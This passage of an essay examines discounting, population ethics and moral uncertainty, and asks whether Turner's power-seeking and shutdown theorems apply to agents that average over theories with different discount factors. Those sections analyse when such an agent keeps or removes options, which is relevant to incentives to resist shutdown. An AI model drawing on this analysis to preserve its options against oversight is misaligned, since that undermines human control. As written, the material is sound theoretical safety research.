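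Greaves's main objection is that necessitarianism makes the ranking of two options depend on what else is available. Suppose a person X exists in every outcome, while another person Y exists in outcomes A and B but not in C. If only A and B are available, Y's welfare counts. Once C is added, Y's welfare no longer counts, so the ranking of A and B may reverse even though neither outcome has changed. Some philosophers reply that this dependence can be a virtue, because what we owe to people may depend on what we could have done for them.

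But the power-seeking theorems are awkward to apply to necessitarianism. They assume that each state's reward stays the same when the agent gains an option, so an extra option can never make the agent worse off. For a necessitarian, keeping open an option in which Y never exists can make Y's welfare irrelevant to the choice between the other options.

### Suffering in the distant future

The procreation asymmetry can make the far future matter a great deal. Suppose that the 8 billion people alive today each have 40 good years left, worth one unit of welfare a year, for a total of 320 billion units. Suppose that the population stays at 8 billion and that 1% of later people have miserable lives, worth −1 unit a year. Their suffering adds up to 80 million units a year, so after 4,000 years it exceeds the remaining welfare of everyone alive today, and over a million years it is 250 times as great.

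If such suffering were all that counted, preventing the future would look like the best option. Thomas shows how easily a theory can lead to this conclusion with a choice between creating nobody and creating three people with welfare levels of 10, 10 and −1. A view that minimises complaints favours creating nobody, because the third person, if created, would have a complaint. Thomas responds with the philosopher Joshua Gert's distinction between reasons that require an action and reasons that merely justify it. The happiness of the first two people does not require anyone to create them, but it can justify creating all three.

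Thomas's theories express this by letting happiness offset a reason against an action without outweighing it. The offset can reduce the reason to zero but can't turn it into a reason in favour. Consider two policies that would each cost present people 10 units:

- One replaces a possible "drab" future, in which lives are barely worth living on average and some are miserable, with a future of good lives. If the expected suffering in the drab future is 100 units, the balance is 90 in favour of the policy.
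- The other removes a risk of extinction. The balance starts at −10, and the happiness of the extra people can raise it to zero at most. The policy is permissible, but nobody is required to adopt it.

These figures follow Thomas's narrow, "soft" theory. On "hard" theories, the happiness of extra people cannot make up for costs to people who exist anyway, so in a choice between preventing extinction and doing nothing, the agent should do nothing. Each of Thomas's four main theories is either narrow or wide, and either hard or soft. When both policies are available, all four reject doing nothing, as long as the expected suffering in the drab future exceeds the cost to present people. They allow considerable sacrifice for the distant future, but they require it in order to make later lives better or less miserable, not to ensure that there are later lives.

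Defenders of the asymmetry still have to explain why happiness and suffering should differ in this way. In *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, Frick (2020) argues that our reasons to give people well-being are conditional on those people existing. Similarly, we have reason to keep the promises we make, but no reason to make promises just so that we can keep them. On this account, if there will be people in 500 years, we have reason to make their lives go well, and the delay itself does not weaken that reason.

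Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, consider Frick's account more plausible than earlier ones but dispute how much of the asymmetry it explains. *Against Conditional Beneficence* objects that Frick's contrast between reasons concerned with states of affairs and reasons concerned with people conflates two distinctions. Jeff McMahan has attacked the asymmetry directly. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, replies that McMahan's most compelling arguments do not quite establish their conclusion.

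Neutrality about happy lives also has a logical problem, which Greaves takes from John Broome. Suppose that adding a person with welfare 5 leaves the world as good as before, and that adding the same person with welfare 100 does too. The two additions would then be equally good, yet the second is plainly better. The usual response is to deny that neutral additions leave the world "equally good". The worlds with and without the added person may instead be incomparable, or either choice may be permissible.

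Permissions of this kind can produce cycles. In one of Thomas's cases, Adam can live alone with welfare 100, live with two others with all three at 105, or live at 95 with the others at 125. The second option is better for Adam than the first and gives the others good lives. The third gives the same three people more total welfare than the second. But on a hard view, the agent should choose the first over the third, since Adam is better off and there is no need to create the others. Thomas resolves such cycles with a method from voting theory. No set of fixed rewards can reproduce the pairwise judgements, because if the third option's reward is higher than the second's, and the second's is higher than the first's, then the third's must also be higher than the first's.

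### A set of people that changes

Even a theory whose principle never changes can lead an agent to change its mind as new people are born. For a presentist today, human extinction in 100 years is no loss, because everyone who now counts will be dead by then. In year 99, if the population is still 8 billion with an average of 40 years left, the same extinction would take away 320 billion life-years, so the agent would want to prevent a disaster that it earlier had no reason to prevent.

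The agent can also reverse smaller plans. In the survivor example, with births replacing deaths, suppose a project would reduce welfare by 10 units in year 20 and increase it by 14 units in year 40, with each amount spread equally over everyone alive at the time. In year 0, the agent counts 75% of the loss and 50% of the gain, because those are the shares that fall on people already alive. The loss of 7.5 exceeds the gain of 7, so the agent plans not to carry out the project. In year 20, everyone who bears the loss is alive, as are 75% of those who will receive the gain. The agent now counts a gain of 10.5 against a loss of 10, so it favors the project.

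The agent has become more patient about the project without learning anything new. A constant discount rate would not cause this reversal, because the relative weight of years 20 and 40 would stay the same. The presentist's horizon moves forward one year each year, so the agent never reaches it, though it always plans as if the future ends in 80 years.

Necessitarians face a similar problem, since people whose existence once depended on a choice become necessary once they are born. Thomas notes that Christopher Meacham's well-known wide view is also inconsistent over time, and proposes an alternative that avoids this. Economists have met the problem in a different form. Calvo and Obstfeld's *Optimal Time-Consistent Fiscal Policy with Uncertain Lifetimes* shows that when people with different life expectancies live at the same time, some plausible ways of adding up their welfare lead a government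 to make plans it will later want to abandon. The paper suggests restrictions on social preferences that prevent this.

A presentist agent could remove the inconsistency by fixing the list of people at its first decision and never adding to it. It would then stick to its plans, but children born even a day later would never count, and after 80 years it would have nobody left to care about.

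## Does averaging over moral theories make an agent farsighted?

Averaging over moral theories can make an agent farsighted even if it thinks the farsighted theories are probably wrong. Suppose an agent has credence 0.9 in a near-term theory with discount factor γ = 0.5, and credence 0.1 in a farsighted theory with γ = 0.999. If both theories value present welfare equally, about 98% of the agent's weight on the future lies more than ten steps ahead. If the agent instead scales the theories so that each has the same total weight over time, that share is 10%. The answer therefore depends on how to compare value across theories, which philosophers dispute.

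### Why the lowest discount rate governs the distant future

Assume for now that the two theories agree about how good each state is and differ only in discounting. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness then gives rewards more than one step away greater weight than the average discount factor would, because it averages each outcome's value across the theories, and the value of a reward t steps away depends on γ^t. A reward ten steps away has a weight of 0.001 on the near-term theory and 0.99 on the farsighted one, so its average weight is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.10. The average discount factor is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.999 = 0.55, which would give the same reward a weight of only 0.55¹⁰ = 0.0025.

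| Steps ahead | Weight using the average γ | Average of the two weights | Fraction of the average left after one more step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.0025 | 0.10 | 0.995 |
| 100 | 10⁻²⁶ | 0.09 | 0.999 |

The last column rises towards 0.999 because the near-term theory soon gives later rewards almost no weight, so their relative weights depend almost entirely on the farsighted theory. The agent's discount rate therefore falls as rewards get further away, which can lead it to change its plans.

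The economist Martin Weitzman proved a general version of this result for uncertainty about interest rates. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, considers several scenarios, each with its own probability p and long-run rate r. If the rates are constant, the average weight on a dollar at time t is

A(t) = p₁e^(−r₁t) + p₂e^(−r₂t) + …

A(t) falls at a weighted average of the rates r, with each rate weighted by its term's share of the sum. Terms with higher rates shrink faster, so the term with the lowest rate eventually makes up almost the whole sum, and A(t) then falls at close to that rate.

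The same algebra applies if the p's are credences in moral theories and the r's are rates of pure time preference. An agent that divides its credence equally between Stern's 0.1% and Nordhaus's 1.5% starts with an effective rate of 0.8% a year, which falls to 0.38% after 100 years and 0.10% after 500. Weitzman advises averaging "discount factors", by which he means the total weight at a date, corresponding to γ^t rather than γ.

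Weitzman's argument has influenced public policy. The UK and France have adopted declining discount rates, an approach that *Declining Discount Rates* (Cropper, Freeman and colleagues, 2014) credits to Weitzman. The paper asks whether the US should adopt them too.

It is easy to make the mistake of averaging the discount rates themselves. In one online discussion, a writer argued that moral uncertainty weakens longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a moral priority. The writer reasoned that the expected discount rate is positive because there are many plausible reasons to discount later lives and few to give them extra weight. Another participant replied, citing Weitzman's result, that a zero rate dominates the calculation if it has a non-trivial chance of being correct. The writer agreed and withdrew the objection.

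Price also describes discounting under moral uncertainty as a trade-off, where reasons for a fairly high rate and reasons for a zero rate would probably lead to a low positive rate. By Weitzman's argument, the effective rate would then keep falling towards zero over time. Price wants to include some credence in negative rates, which Weitzman's proof excludes. Suppose an agent has 1% credence in a constant rate of −1% a year and 99% credence in a rate of 1.5%. The weight the agent gives to later welfare falls at first, but welfare in year 500 gets about 1.5 times as much weight as welfare today, and the weight keeps rising after that.

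### Stopping or waiting with two theories

In the earlier stop-or-wait example, an agent could stop in a state worth r per period, or wait d periods without reward for the best of k other states, worth M. An agent with several theories uses its average weight on each period. Stopping is worth r times the sum of all these weights, and waiting is worth M times the sum of the weights after the delay. Waiting is therefore better when r is less than M times the tail share after d periods. With uniform rewards,

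P(waiting is optimal) = tail share × k/(k + 1).

For a single theory, the tail share is γ^d, and the threshold for a choice of three states is again two thirds.

Suppose the delay is ten steps and the first reward from stopping would arrive one step from now. On a common scale, both theories give a reward received now a weight of 1. Their weights from the next step onwards add up to γ/(1 − γ), which is 1 for the near-term theory and 999 for the farsighted one. This gives

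tail share = (0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.1 × 999 × 0.999¹⁰)/(0.9 + 0.1 × 999) = 98.9/100.8 = 0.98.

Waiting is optimal for 74% of reward draws, compared with 0.07% for an agent that is certain of the near-term theory. A credence of about 0.2% in the farsighted theory would be enough to raise the tail share to two thirds. If the rewards from stopping began immediately, the tail share would be 97%, and the credence needed to reach two thirds would be about 0.4%.

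The agent could instead scale each theory's weights to sum to 1. The tail share is then 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.999¹⁰ = 0.10, and waiting is optimal for only about 7% of reward draws. The agent would need a credence of about 67% in the farsighted theory to reach the threshold of two thirds.

The difference remains as the farsighted theory's γ approaches 1, the case that the shutdown theorems cover. On the common scale, that theory's total weight grows without limit, so the tail share approaches 1 however small the credence in the theory. With equal totals, the theory's share of the weight always equals its credence, so the tail share stays at about 0.10.

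The choice of scale also affects behaviour when the theories are less extreme. An agent with equal credence in Stern's and Nordhaus's discount rates would usually wait up to about 341 years for the choice of three states on the common scale, but only 62 years on the scale that gives the theories equal totals. The limit is 405 years with Stern's rate alone and 27 years with Nordhaus's.

### The case for a common scale

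The scale is disputable because multiplying all of a theory's values by ten does not change how it ranks options. Some philosophers conclude that we cannot meaningfully compare the size of a moral loss on one theory with the size of a gain on another. MacAskill and colleagues reply that some comparisons seem obvious. For example, one form of utilitarianism counts only humans and another also counts animals. The two seem to give human welfare the same value and differ only in whether animals count too.

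Theories that differ only in discounting seem just as easy to compare, since they agree about the value of relieving pain now. Scaling them to equal totals removes this agreement. In the example, a reward at the next step gets a weight of 0.5 on the near-term theory and 0.001 on the farsighted one. Someone who switched from the first theory to the second would have to conclude that pain at the next step matters 500 times less than they had thought, even though they switched because they came to think that later pain matters more.

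MacAskill and colleagues make a similar point with the example of a person who gradually comes to believe that nothing matters. He first decides that art has no value, then that other people's interests don't either, and finally that even his own happiness doesn't. Less seems to be at stake for him at each step. But if every theory must have the same overall spread of values, each loss makes the things he still cares about more important, until all value suddenly disappears at the last step.

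Theories can have a common scale without agreeing about the present. In another of their cases, Sophie values her family's welfare above that of strangers, then comes to think that everyone's welfare counts equally. She might decide that strangers matter as much as she had thought her family did, or that her family matters only as much as she had thought strangers did. The two resulting theories rank all options the same way, but more is at stake on the first.

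The same ambiguity arises for someone who stops discounting for kinship. They might raise the weight of distant descendants to that of the present generation, which gives the common scale used above. Or they might lower the present generation's weight to that of distant descendants, which Mogensen thought should be at least 1/500. In the two-theory example, dividing the farsighted theory's weights by 500 reduces the tail share from 0.98 to 0.18. So even philosophers who accept common scales can disagree about how farsighted the agent should be.

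### The case for normalisation

Normalisation sets each theory's scale by a mathematical feature of its values, such as the difference between its best and worst options. Ted Lockhart proposed equalising this range by analogy with an election, in which each voter has one vote however strongly they feel. The equal-total scale is an example of this approach because, if the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, the best possible future is worth the theory's total weight and the worst is worth nothing.

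Such methods are most attractive when theories have no clear common unit. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the problem with total and average utilitarianism. If we scale the two theories to agree about the stakes in a world with one person, the total view will determine almost every real choice that affects population size, because the real world contains billions of people. If we scale them to agree in a world with 10¹⁰⁰ people, the average view will determine almost every such choice. Either scale favours one theory without apparent justification.

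For theories that really are incomparable, MacAskill and colleagues recommend variance voting, which rescales each theory's values so that all theories have the same variance, or spread, across options. A theory on which all options are equally good has no influence on a decision, and the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) measures how far a theory is from such indifference. Equal variance therefore gives theories what MacAskill and colleagues call "equal say", before each is weighted by its credence.

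How variance voting affects the two-theory example depends on which options the agent includes. Suppose that each possible future has an independent random reward at every step. A theory's standard deviation is then proportional to

√(γ² + γ⁴ + γ⁶ + …) = γ/√(1 − γ²).

Dividing each theory's weights by this quantity gives a tail share of 0.73. If each possible future instead has the same reward at every step, the standard deviation is proportional to the total weight, and the tail share is 0.10 again.

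MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer a narrow version of normalisation, which uses only the options available in the decision at hand, because nobody can survey every conceivable option. When the only options are stopping and waiting, normalisation makes the difference in value between them the same size on both theories. The agent then chooses the option that is better according to the theory it has more credence in, however much is at stake on each theory.

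| Method of comparison | Tail share at 10% credence | Credence needed to wait in most draws |
|---|---|---|
| Equal value for present welfare | 0.98 | 0.2% |
| Equal variance, independent rewards at every step | 0.73 | 7% |
| Equal variance, only two available options | Not applicable | Just over 50% |
| Equal total weight | 0.10 | 67% |

MacAskill and colleagues do not think normalisation shows how comparable theories actually compare. Their view therefore supports a common scale for theories that differ only in discounting. Normalisation is easier to justify when the agent is uncertain between, say, totalism and a morality of promises and rights with no obvious unit of welfare.

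Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, proposes a different source for the scale. The agent asks how strongly it would desire each option if it supposed a given theory were true, and averages those desires. The desires can reflect self-interest as well as moral commitment, so on this proposal an agent's farsightedness depends partly on its motivation. A person who would give up little for later generations even if certain of totalism would not become very farsighted by giving it a credence of 10%.

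### Totalism in large populations

A large number of people at stake can give a moral theory more influence, just as a long time horizon can. In *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, Greaves and Ord (2017) consider an agent uncertain between totalism and several rivals, including presentism, necessitarianism and the view that average welfare is what matters. They show that if enough future people are at stake, the agent follows totalism on questions such as extinction and space settlement, provided that its credence in totalism is above zero and the scale used to compare the theories doesn't change with population size.

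Suppose present people can accept a small loss of welfare to reduce the risk of extinction. For a presentist, the loss is the same however many people might live later. For a totalist, the benefit grows in proportion to that number, so if the number is large enough, the benefit outweighs the loss even after the agent multiplies it by a tiny credence in totalism.

To see whether this could happen in practice, Greaves and Ord suppose that humanity can expect to last another million years, with 7 billion new people each century. Present people can give up 0.1% of their lifetime welfare to cut the risk of imminent extinction by one in 100,000. The sacrifice is equivalent to 7 million lives, and the expected benefit is 700 million lives. On a common scale, the agent should accept the sacrifice if its credence in totalism is more than about 1% of its credence in person-affecting views. In another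 example, where humanity could settle 100,000 planets, this threshold is about one in 100 million.

These figures depend on humanity's expected lifespan. If the risk of extinction were 20% in every century, as in Thorstad's simplest model, the expected future would contain only four more centuries of people. The same reduction in risk would then save about 280,000 lives in expectation, but the sacrifice would be equivalent to losing 7 million, so the sacrifice would be wrong even under totalism. Greaves and Ord find that totalism can still dominate under some structural methods of comparison, but only in a more complicated set of circumstances.

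The dominant theory may also differ from totalism. On critical-level theories, adding a person improves the world only if that person's welfare exceeds a certain level. Greaves and Ord show that credences in several such theories have the same effect as their total credence in a single theory, whose critical level is the average of the others weighted by credence. For example, a credence of 40% in totalism, which has a critical level of zero, and 10% in a theory with a level of 10 has the same effect as a credence of 50% in a theory with a level of 2. If most later lives would have welfare below the average level, the agent will care just as much about the distant future but prefer it to contain fewer people.

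### Fanaticism

Critics see this kind of dominance as a reason not to maximise expected choiceworthiness. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, argues that the rule is fanatical, meaning that a theory the agent considers almost certainly false can determine the agent's decisions if the stakes are high enough according to that theory. In the classic case, Pascal's mugging, a mugger promises an astronomical reward in return for a wallet. If the reward is large enough, handing over the wallet has the highest expected value, however unlikely the promise is to be true.

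In the two-theory example, averaging becomes fanatical if the farsighted theory's γ is high enough. With a γ of 0.999, waiting is usually better once the agent's credence in that theory reaches about one in 500. With a γ of 0.999999999, a credence of two in a billion is enough.

Greaves and Ord reply that ordinary cases are closer to insurance than to the mugging. People reasonably insure their homes even though the chance of ever making a claim is well below 1%. Given the state of the debate, an honest enquirer should probably have at least 1% credence in totalism or a critical-level theory. They contrast this with the idea that setting cats on fire for fun is extremely good, which deserves far less credence and should not determine anyone's decisions. This answers the charge of acting on an absurdly small chance for an agent with 10% credence in a farsighted theory, but not for an agent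 that relies on a credence of two in a billion.

MacAskill and colleagues add that fanaticism also arises under factual uncertainty. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and destroy the planet. The right response was to investigate how likely this was, not to pretend that the loss would be smaller. They expect that the best solution to fanaticism under factual uncertainty will also work under moral uncertainty.

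Baker doubts this. A common proposal in decision theory is to cap the value of an outcome. A person might adopt a cap for their own preferences, but totalism has none, since each additional happy life adds as much value as the one before. An agent with any credence in unbounded totalism therefore still faces the problem. Baker accepts that normalisation avoids fanaticism, but objects that it does so by making the agent insensitive to the stakes. If theories are normalised to have equal totals, for example, the farsighted theory has the same overall weight whether its horizon is a thousand steps or a trillion.

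Sensitivity to stakes is also one of the rule's main attractions. Makins notes that this same sensitivity lets unlikely theories dominate. Greaves and Ord do not consider it unreasonable to reject the rule because of such results, but they point out that anyone who does needs an alternative.

### Infinite totals

An undiscounted theory applied to an endless future can give infinite totals. If an option has infinite value on one theory and infinite disvalue on another, its expected choiceworthiness is undefined. MacAskill and colleagues think that real agents should have some credence in theories of both kinds for any option they face. If so, maximizing expected choiceworthiness would never give an answer. Baker considers replacing ordinary infinity with a number system in which infinite quantities can differ in size. This restores an answer in many cases, but then even a tiny ordinary probability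 of infinite value outweighs every finite consideration.

The stop-or-wait example is easier, because the overtaking criterion can compare the options. If M is greater than r, the running total from waiting eventually passes the total from stopping, and its lead grows without limit. Stopping is better by only a finite amount under the near-term theory, so on the common scale, an agent with any credence in the undiscounted theory waits whenever M is greater than r. This happens for 75% of draws with three states.

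The agent cannot scale the theories to equal totals if one total is infinite, but it can scale the farsighted theory first and then let γ approach 1. The theory's contribution then becomes the long-run average reward per step, which the shutdown theorems use. An agent with 10% credence in the theory would maximise a mixture of 90% normalised near-term value and 10% long-run average reward. It would avoid a bad permanent outcome if nothing else were at stake, but it could still accept one for a large enough short-term gain.

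Infinite weight can arise even if the agent is certain that the correct rate is above zero. *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Discounting* considers an uncertain rate of pure time preference and one simple model of climate damage. If there is even a tiny probability that the rate lies close to zero, the expected discounted harm grows without limit. A uniform spread of credence over rates between 0 and 1% a year shows why. The average weight on welfare t years from now is

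(1 − e^(−0.01t))/(0.01t),

which is close to 100/t when t is large. Weights that fall this slowly have an infinite sum, so any finite period contains a negligible share of the total. On the common scale, the agent would be as willing to wait as one that did not discount at all.

### Theories that value states differently

So far, the theories have agreed about how good each state is. Weitzman makes a similar assumption, that an investment's payoff does not depend on which interest rate turns out to be correct. Moral theories with different horizons usually disagree about values too, so the agent has to calculate each option's value on each theory and then average the results. It cannot average the weights and apply them to one set of rewards.

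On a common scale, a farsighted theory still has a large advantage. Suppose that in the two-theory example, one option is better by x per step forever on the near-term theory, and the other by y per step forever on the farsighted theory. The agent compares 0.9x with 99.9y, so it chooses the near-term theory's option only if x is more than 111 times y. This could happen if the two options are almost equally good on the farsighted theory, because a long horizon gives a theory influence only over choices with significant stakes on that theory.

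Farsighted theories can also conflict. Suppose the agent divides its 10% credence equally between totalism and a theory that counts only suffering, both with a γ of 0.999. If humanity survives, each later step is worth +1 on totalism and −1 on the suffering-focused theory. These contributions cancel, so whether the agent tries to ensure humanity's survival depends on the near-term theory, even though that theory accounts for less than 1% of the agent's total weight on the future.

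A farsighted mixture also may not preserve options. In the earlier example with two theories that disagreed about *chocolate* and *hug*, the agent took *candy* at every discount factor because it did not expect to learn which theory was correct. The same can happen if most of the agent's credence is in a near-term theory and the rest is split equally between two farsighted theories with those values. The mixture may place nearly all its weight on the distant future, but *candy* is worth 0.6 per step on both farsighted theories, while *chocolate* and *hug* each have an expected value of 0.5. Looking further ahead makes this permanent difference matter more, so the agent has a stronger reason to take *candy* and give up the choice.

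## Do the theorems hold for an agent with no single discount factor?

The theorems do not hold as stated for such an agent. Turner and colleagues proved them for an agent with one discount factor γ and a reward that depends only on the current state. An agent that averages over theories with different discount factors has neither. It is also prone to time inconsistency, meaning that it may plan to do something it will no longer prefer when the time comes. Such an agent can gain by removing its own options, which a time-consistent agent never does.

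### What the theorems assume

In a standard Markov decision process, an agent that returns to a state faces the same problem as before. It therefore has a stationary optimal policy, one that always takes the same action in the same state. Turner and colleagues describe the agent's possible futures using only stationary policies.

A credence-weighted sum of reward functions is itself a reward function if the theories share a discount factor. If they don't, a state s that the agent reaches after t steps contributes

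C₁ × γ₁^t × R₁(s) + C₂ × γ₂^t × R₂(s),

and in general no single γ and R turn this into γ^t × R(s) for every t. Feinberg and Shwartz, in *Mixed Criteria*, make the same point about sums of discounted rewards with different discount factors, and about sums of discounted and long-run average reward. *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* shows that for some of these problems, no stationary policy comes close to the best result, even with finitely many states and actions. The best policy has to take account of how much time has passed.

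### Two people with different discount factors

Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, illustrate the problem with a couple, Constantine and Patience, who choose whatever gives them the greatest total value. Constantine's discount factor is 0.5 and Patience's is 0.8. They must choose between 10 units of welfare each today and 15 each tomorrow. The first option is worth 10 + 10 = 20 to the couple and the second is worth 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5, so they take the 10 today.

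If both rewards come one day later, the 10 units are worth 10 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 13, and the 15 are worth 15 × (0.25 + 0.64) = 13.35. The couple therefore plan to wait for the 15, but a day later they face the original choice and take the 10, even though Constantine prefers the 10 on both days and Patience prefers the 15 on both days.

The couple's joint discount factor is 0.65 between today and tomorrow, 0.685 over the following day, and closer to 0.8 with each later day. Waiting a day is better when the factor exceeds 10/15, or about 0.667, so the couple prefers not to wait from today to tomorrow but prefers to wait over any later day. The same arithmetic applies to one agent with equal credence in two theories. Jackson and Yariv prove that every weighted sum with at least two different discount factors produces reversals of this kind.

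Jackson and Yariv show that if the couple tries to avoid the reversals by adopting a single discount factor between their own, it can reject a proposal that both members favour. Suppose one person has a discount factor of 0, the other has a factor of 1, and the couple uses 0.5. A proposal would add 1 unit of welfare in the first period, remove 6 in the second and add 6 in the third. The first person counts only the first period and the second counts all three equally, so each calculates a net gain of 1. The couple calculates 1 − 3 + 1.5 = −0.5 and rejects the proposal.

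Their general theorem concerns unanimity-respecting methods of combining preferences, under which the group prefers whatever all its members prefer. If such a method is smooth and time-consistent, it must use the discount factor of one of the members. If no two members have the same discount factor, the method must also follow only that member's preferences, making that member a dictator.

Voting doesn't solve the problem either. We can add a third person with a discount factor of 0.5 and a second proposal with changes of +2, −6 and +3. One majority then prefers the first proposal to no change, another prefers the second proposal to the first, and a third prefers no change to the second proposal. An agent that chose by majority vote among its moral theories could have cyclic preferences too.

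### Pitis's impossibility theorem

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, proves a similar result for Markov decision processes. It concerns an agent that combines several objectives, each with its own rewards and discount factor. The theorem uses four axioms:

1. The agent's preferences satisfy the standard conditions for maximising expected value.
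2. The agent is dynamically consistent: what it prefers today for tomorrow is what it will prefer tomorrow.
3. If two options are equally good on every objective, the agent is indifferent between them.
4. The method works for any set of objectives, and each objective can affect the result.

No method satisfies all four axioms if preferences cannot depend on the past. Axioms 1 and 3 require the agent to maximise a weighted sum of the objectives' values, by a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi. If two futures are equally good on the first objective but not on the second, the difference between their weighted sums comes entirely from the second objective. Delaying both futures by one step multiplies that difference by the second objective's discount factor, so axiom 2 requires the agent to use that factor. By the same argument, the agent must use the first objective's factor when two futures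 differ only on the first objective, and it cannot use both factors unless they are equal.

An agent that maximises expected choiceworthiness with fixed credences also maximises a weighted sum of the theories' values. If the theories discount differently, the agent therefore cannot be dynamically consistent.

In Pitis's example, an agent chooses each day between work and play. Play gives a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work gives a reward of 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the values of the two objectives.

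| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. Tomorrow the agent makes the same calculation and plays again. It never starts work, so it ends up following the worst plan in the table.

### The value of removing options

A time-consistent agent never loses by gaining an option, since it can leave the option unused. POWER relies on this because it assumes the agent will follow the best available plan. In the work-or-play example, the best plan is worth 3.20, but an agent that predicts it will keep playing expects only 1.00. If it could remove the option to play from tomorrow on, it would play today, work afterwards and get 3.20. It should be willing to give up as much as 2.20 in value to do this. Even removing the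 option immediately would raise the value to 3.00.

Knowing about the problem doesn't solve it. Suppose the agent correctly expects to play tomorrow whatever it does today. Playing today adds 0.5 and working adds 0.3, so it plays. The agent would work today only if it expected today's choice to affect later ones, for example if it thought one day of play would lead to playing forever.

Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955) analyses this problem for a person deciding how to spread consumption over time. If the weight on later welfare depends on its distance from the present, the person is certain to keep to the original plan only if that weight falls at a constant rate. Otherwise, a person who foresees wanting to depart from the plan can either remove later options, which Strotz calls "precommitment", or choose the best plan that they will actually follow,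 which he calls "consistent planning". People precommit when they join savings schemes with poor returns, and Strotz did so by choosing to receive his nine-month salary over twelve months, even though he earned less interest.

Strotz thought that uncertainty about their future tastes and opportunities keeps people from binding themselves more often. The same uncertainty makes them willing to pay for a wider choice. *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) studies people who choose a menu now and an item from it later. For someone with a preference for flexibility, a menu is at least as good as any smaller menu it contains. Two menus combined may also be better than either alone, for example when a diner doesn't yet know whether they will want fish or meat. Pitis's agent lacks this preference, because it would rather have a menu with only work than one with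 both work and play.

An agent can have a reason to keep an option and a reason to remove it at the same time. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extends Kreps's analysis to agents that sometimes prefer commitment. Suppose that, with probability q, work turns out to be worthless from tomorrow on. If the agent keeps the option of play, it plays every day and gets 1.00. If it removes play from tomorrow on, it gets 0.5 + 2.7 × (1 − q) on average. Removing play is better unless q exceeds about 81%.

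Failing to commit can also use up resources that a farsighted plan would have kept. Suppose an agent has equal credence in Stern's rate of 0.1% a year and Nordhaus's rate of 1.5%, and puts them on a scale that gives present welfare the same value. It spends from an endowment that earns no interest, and the welfare it produces each year is the logarithm of its spending. The best plan starts by spending

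1/(0.5/0.001 + 0.5/0.015) = 0.19%

of the endowment a year and gradually reduces this share to 0.1%, because the lower rate dominates the distant future. But whenever the agent recalculates, the best share to spend now is 0.19% again.

| Years from now | Endowment left under the original plan | Endowment left if the agent keeps recalculating |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 86% | 83% |
| 500 | 57% | 39% |
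| 1,000 | 34% | 15% |

The agent is still quite farsighted, since it behaves like one with a constant discount rate of 0.19%. But after a thousand years it has less than half of what it originally planned to keep.

### Weights that change over time

Pitis solves this by adding a record of past discounting to the state. After each step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor. On the second day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work 0.9. Play is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and work is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the agent works as planned. The record needs only one number per objective.

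Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, reach the same formula from a criticism of Jackson and Yariv. They distinguish three properties:

- Time consistency: the agent will still prefer its current plan when the time comes to carry it out.
- Time invariance: the agent ranks possible futures in the same way whatever the date.
- Stationarity: at any given date, delaying two futures equally does not change their ranking.

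Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. A mixture of discount factors cannot be stationary, so it can be time-consistent only if it is not time-invariant. Millner and Heal argue that Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency includes time invariance, which is why Jackson and Yariv found that only a dictatorship could satisfy it. A group can be time-consistent if each person's weight changes with the calendar date, in proportion to their discount factor raised to the number of periods since the start.

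This distinction also affects how to interpret Jackson and Yariv's experiments, in which subjects chose for groups whose members had different discount factors. Three quarters of the subjects showed present bias, and fewer than 2% met Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency. Millner and Heal reply that the subjects made one-off choices and never had to decide whether to keep to an earlier plan. The experiments therefore provide evidence against stationarity, not time consistency.

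If a morally uncertain agent changes the weights to remain time-consistent, it must act as if its credences had changed, even when it has learned nothing new. The earlier agent has credence 0.9 in a theory with γ = 0.5 and credence 0.1 in one with γ = 0.999. After ten steps, it must act as if its credence in the near-term theory were below 1%. *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Pakhnin, 2021) describes a similar result in economic models where each person has their own consumption. Under any optimal plan that gives weight to everyone, the most patient person eventually consumes almost everything, even if the others are only slightly less patient.

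Millner and Heal defend changing weights with a story about twins who split an inheritance equally at age 60. Ada spends her share quickly and Bertha saves. Ten years later, a planner with time-invariant preferences returns, ignores the past and divides what remains equally, giving Ada some of Bertha's savings. Most people would find this unfair, because Ada has already had her share. For decisions by successive generations, such as how fast to extract a country's oil, Millner and Heal think time invariance describes behaviour better, since each generation will probably decide according to its own views.

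The story about the twins does not fit moral theories well. Ada has a weaker claim at 70 because she enjoyed the money earlier, but a theory does not become less likely to be true because an agent has already acted on it. Someone who still has credence 0.9 in the near-term theory after ten steps has the same reason to follow it as before. The agent could reinterpret the theory as discounting from a fixed starting date, but people who favour their own contemporaries and children do not usually think later generations should favour an earlier agent's contemporaries.

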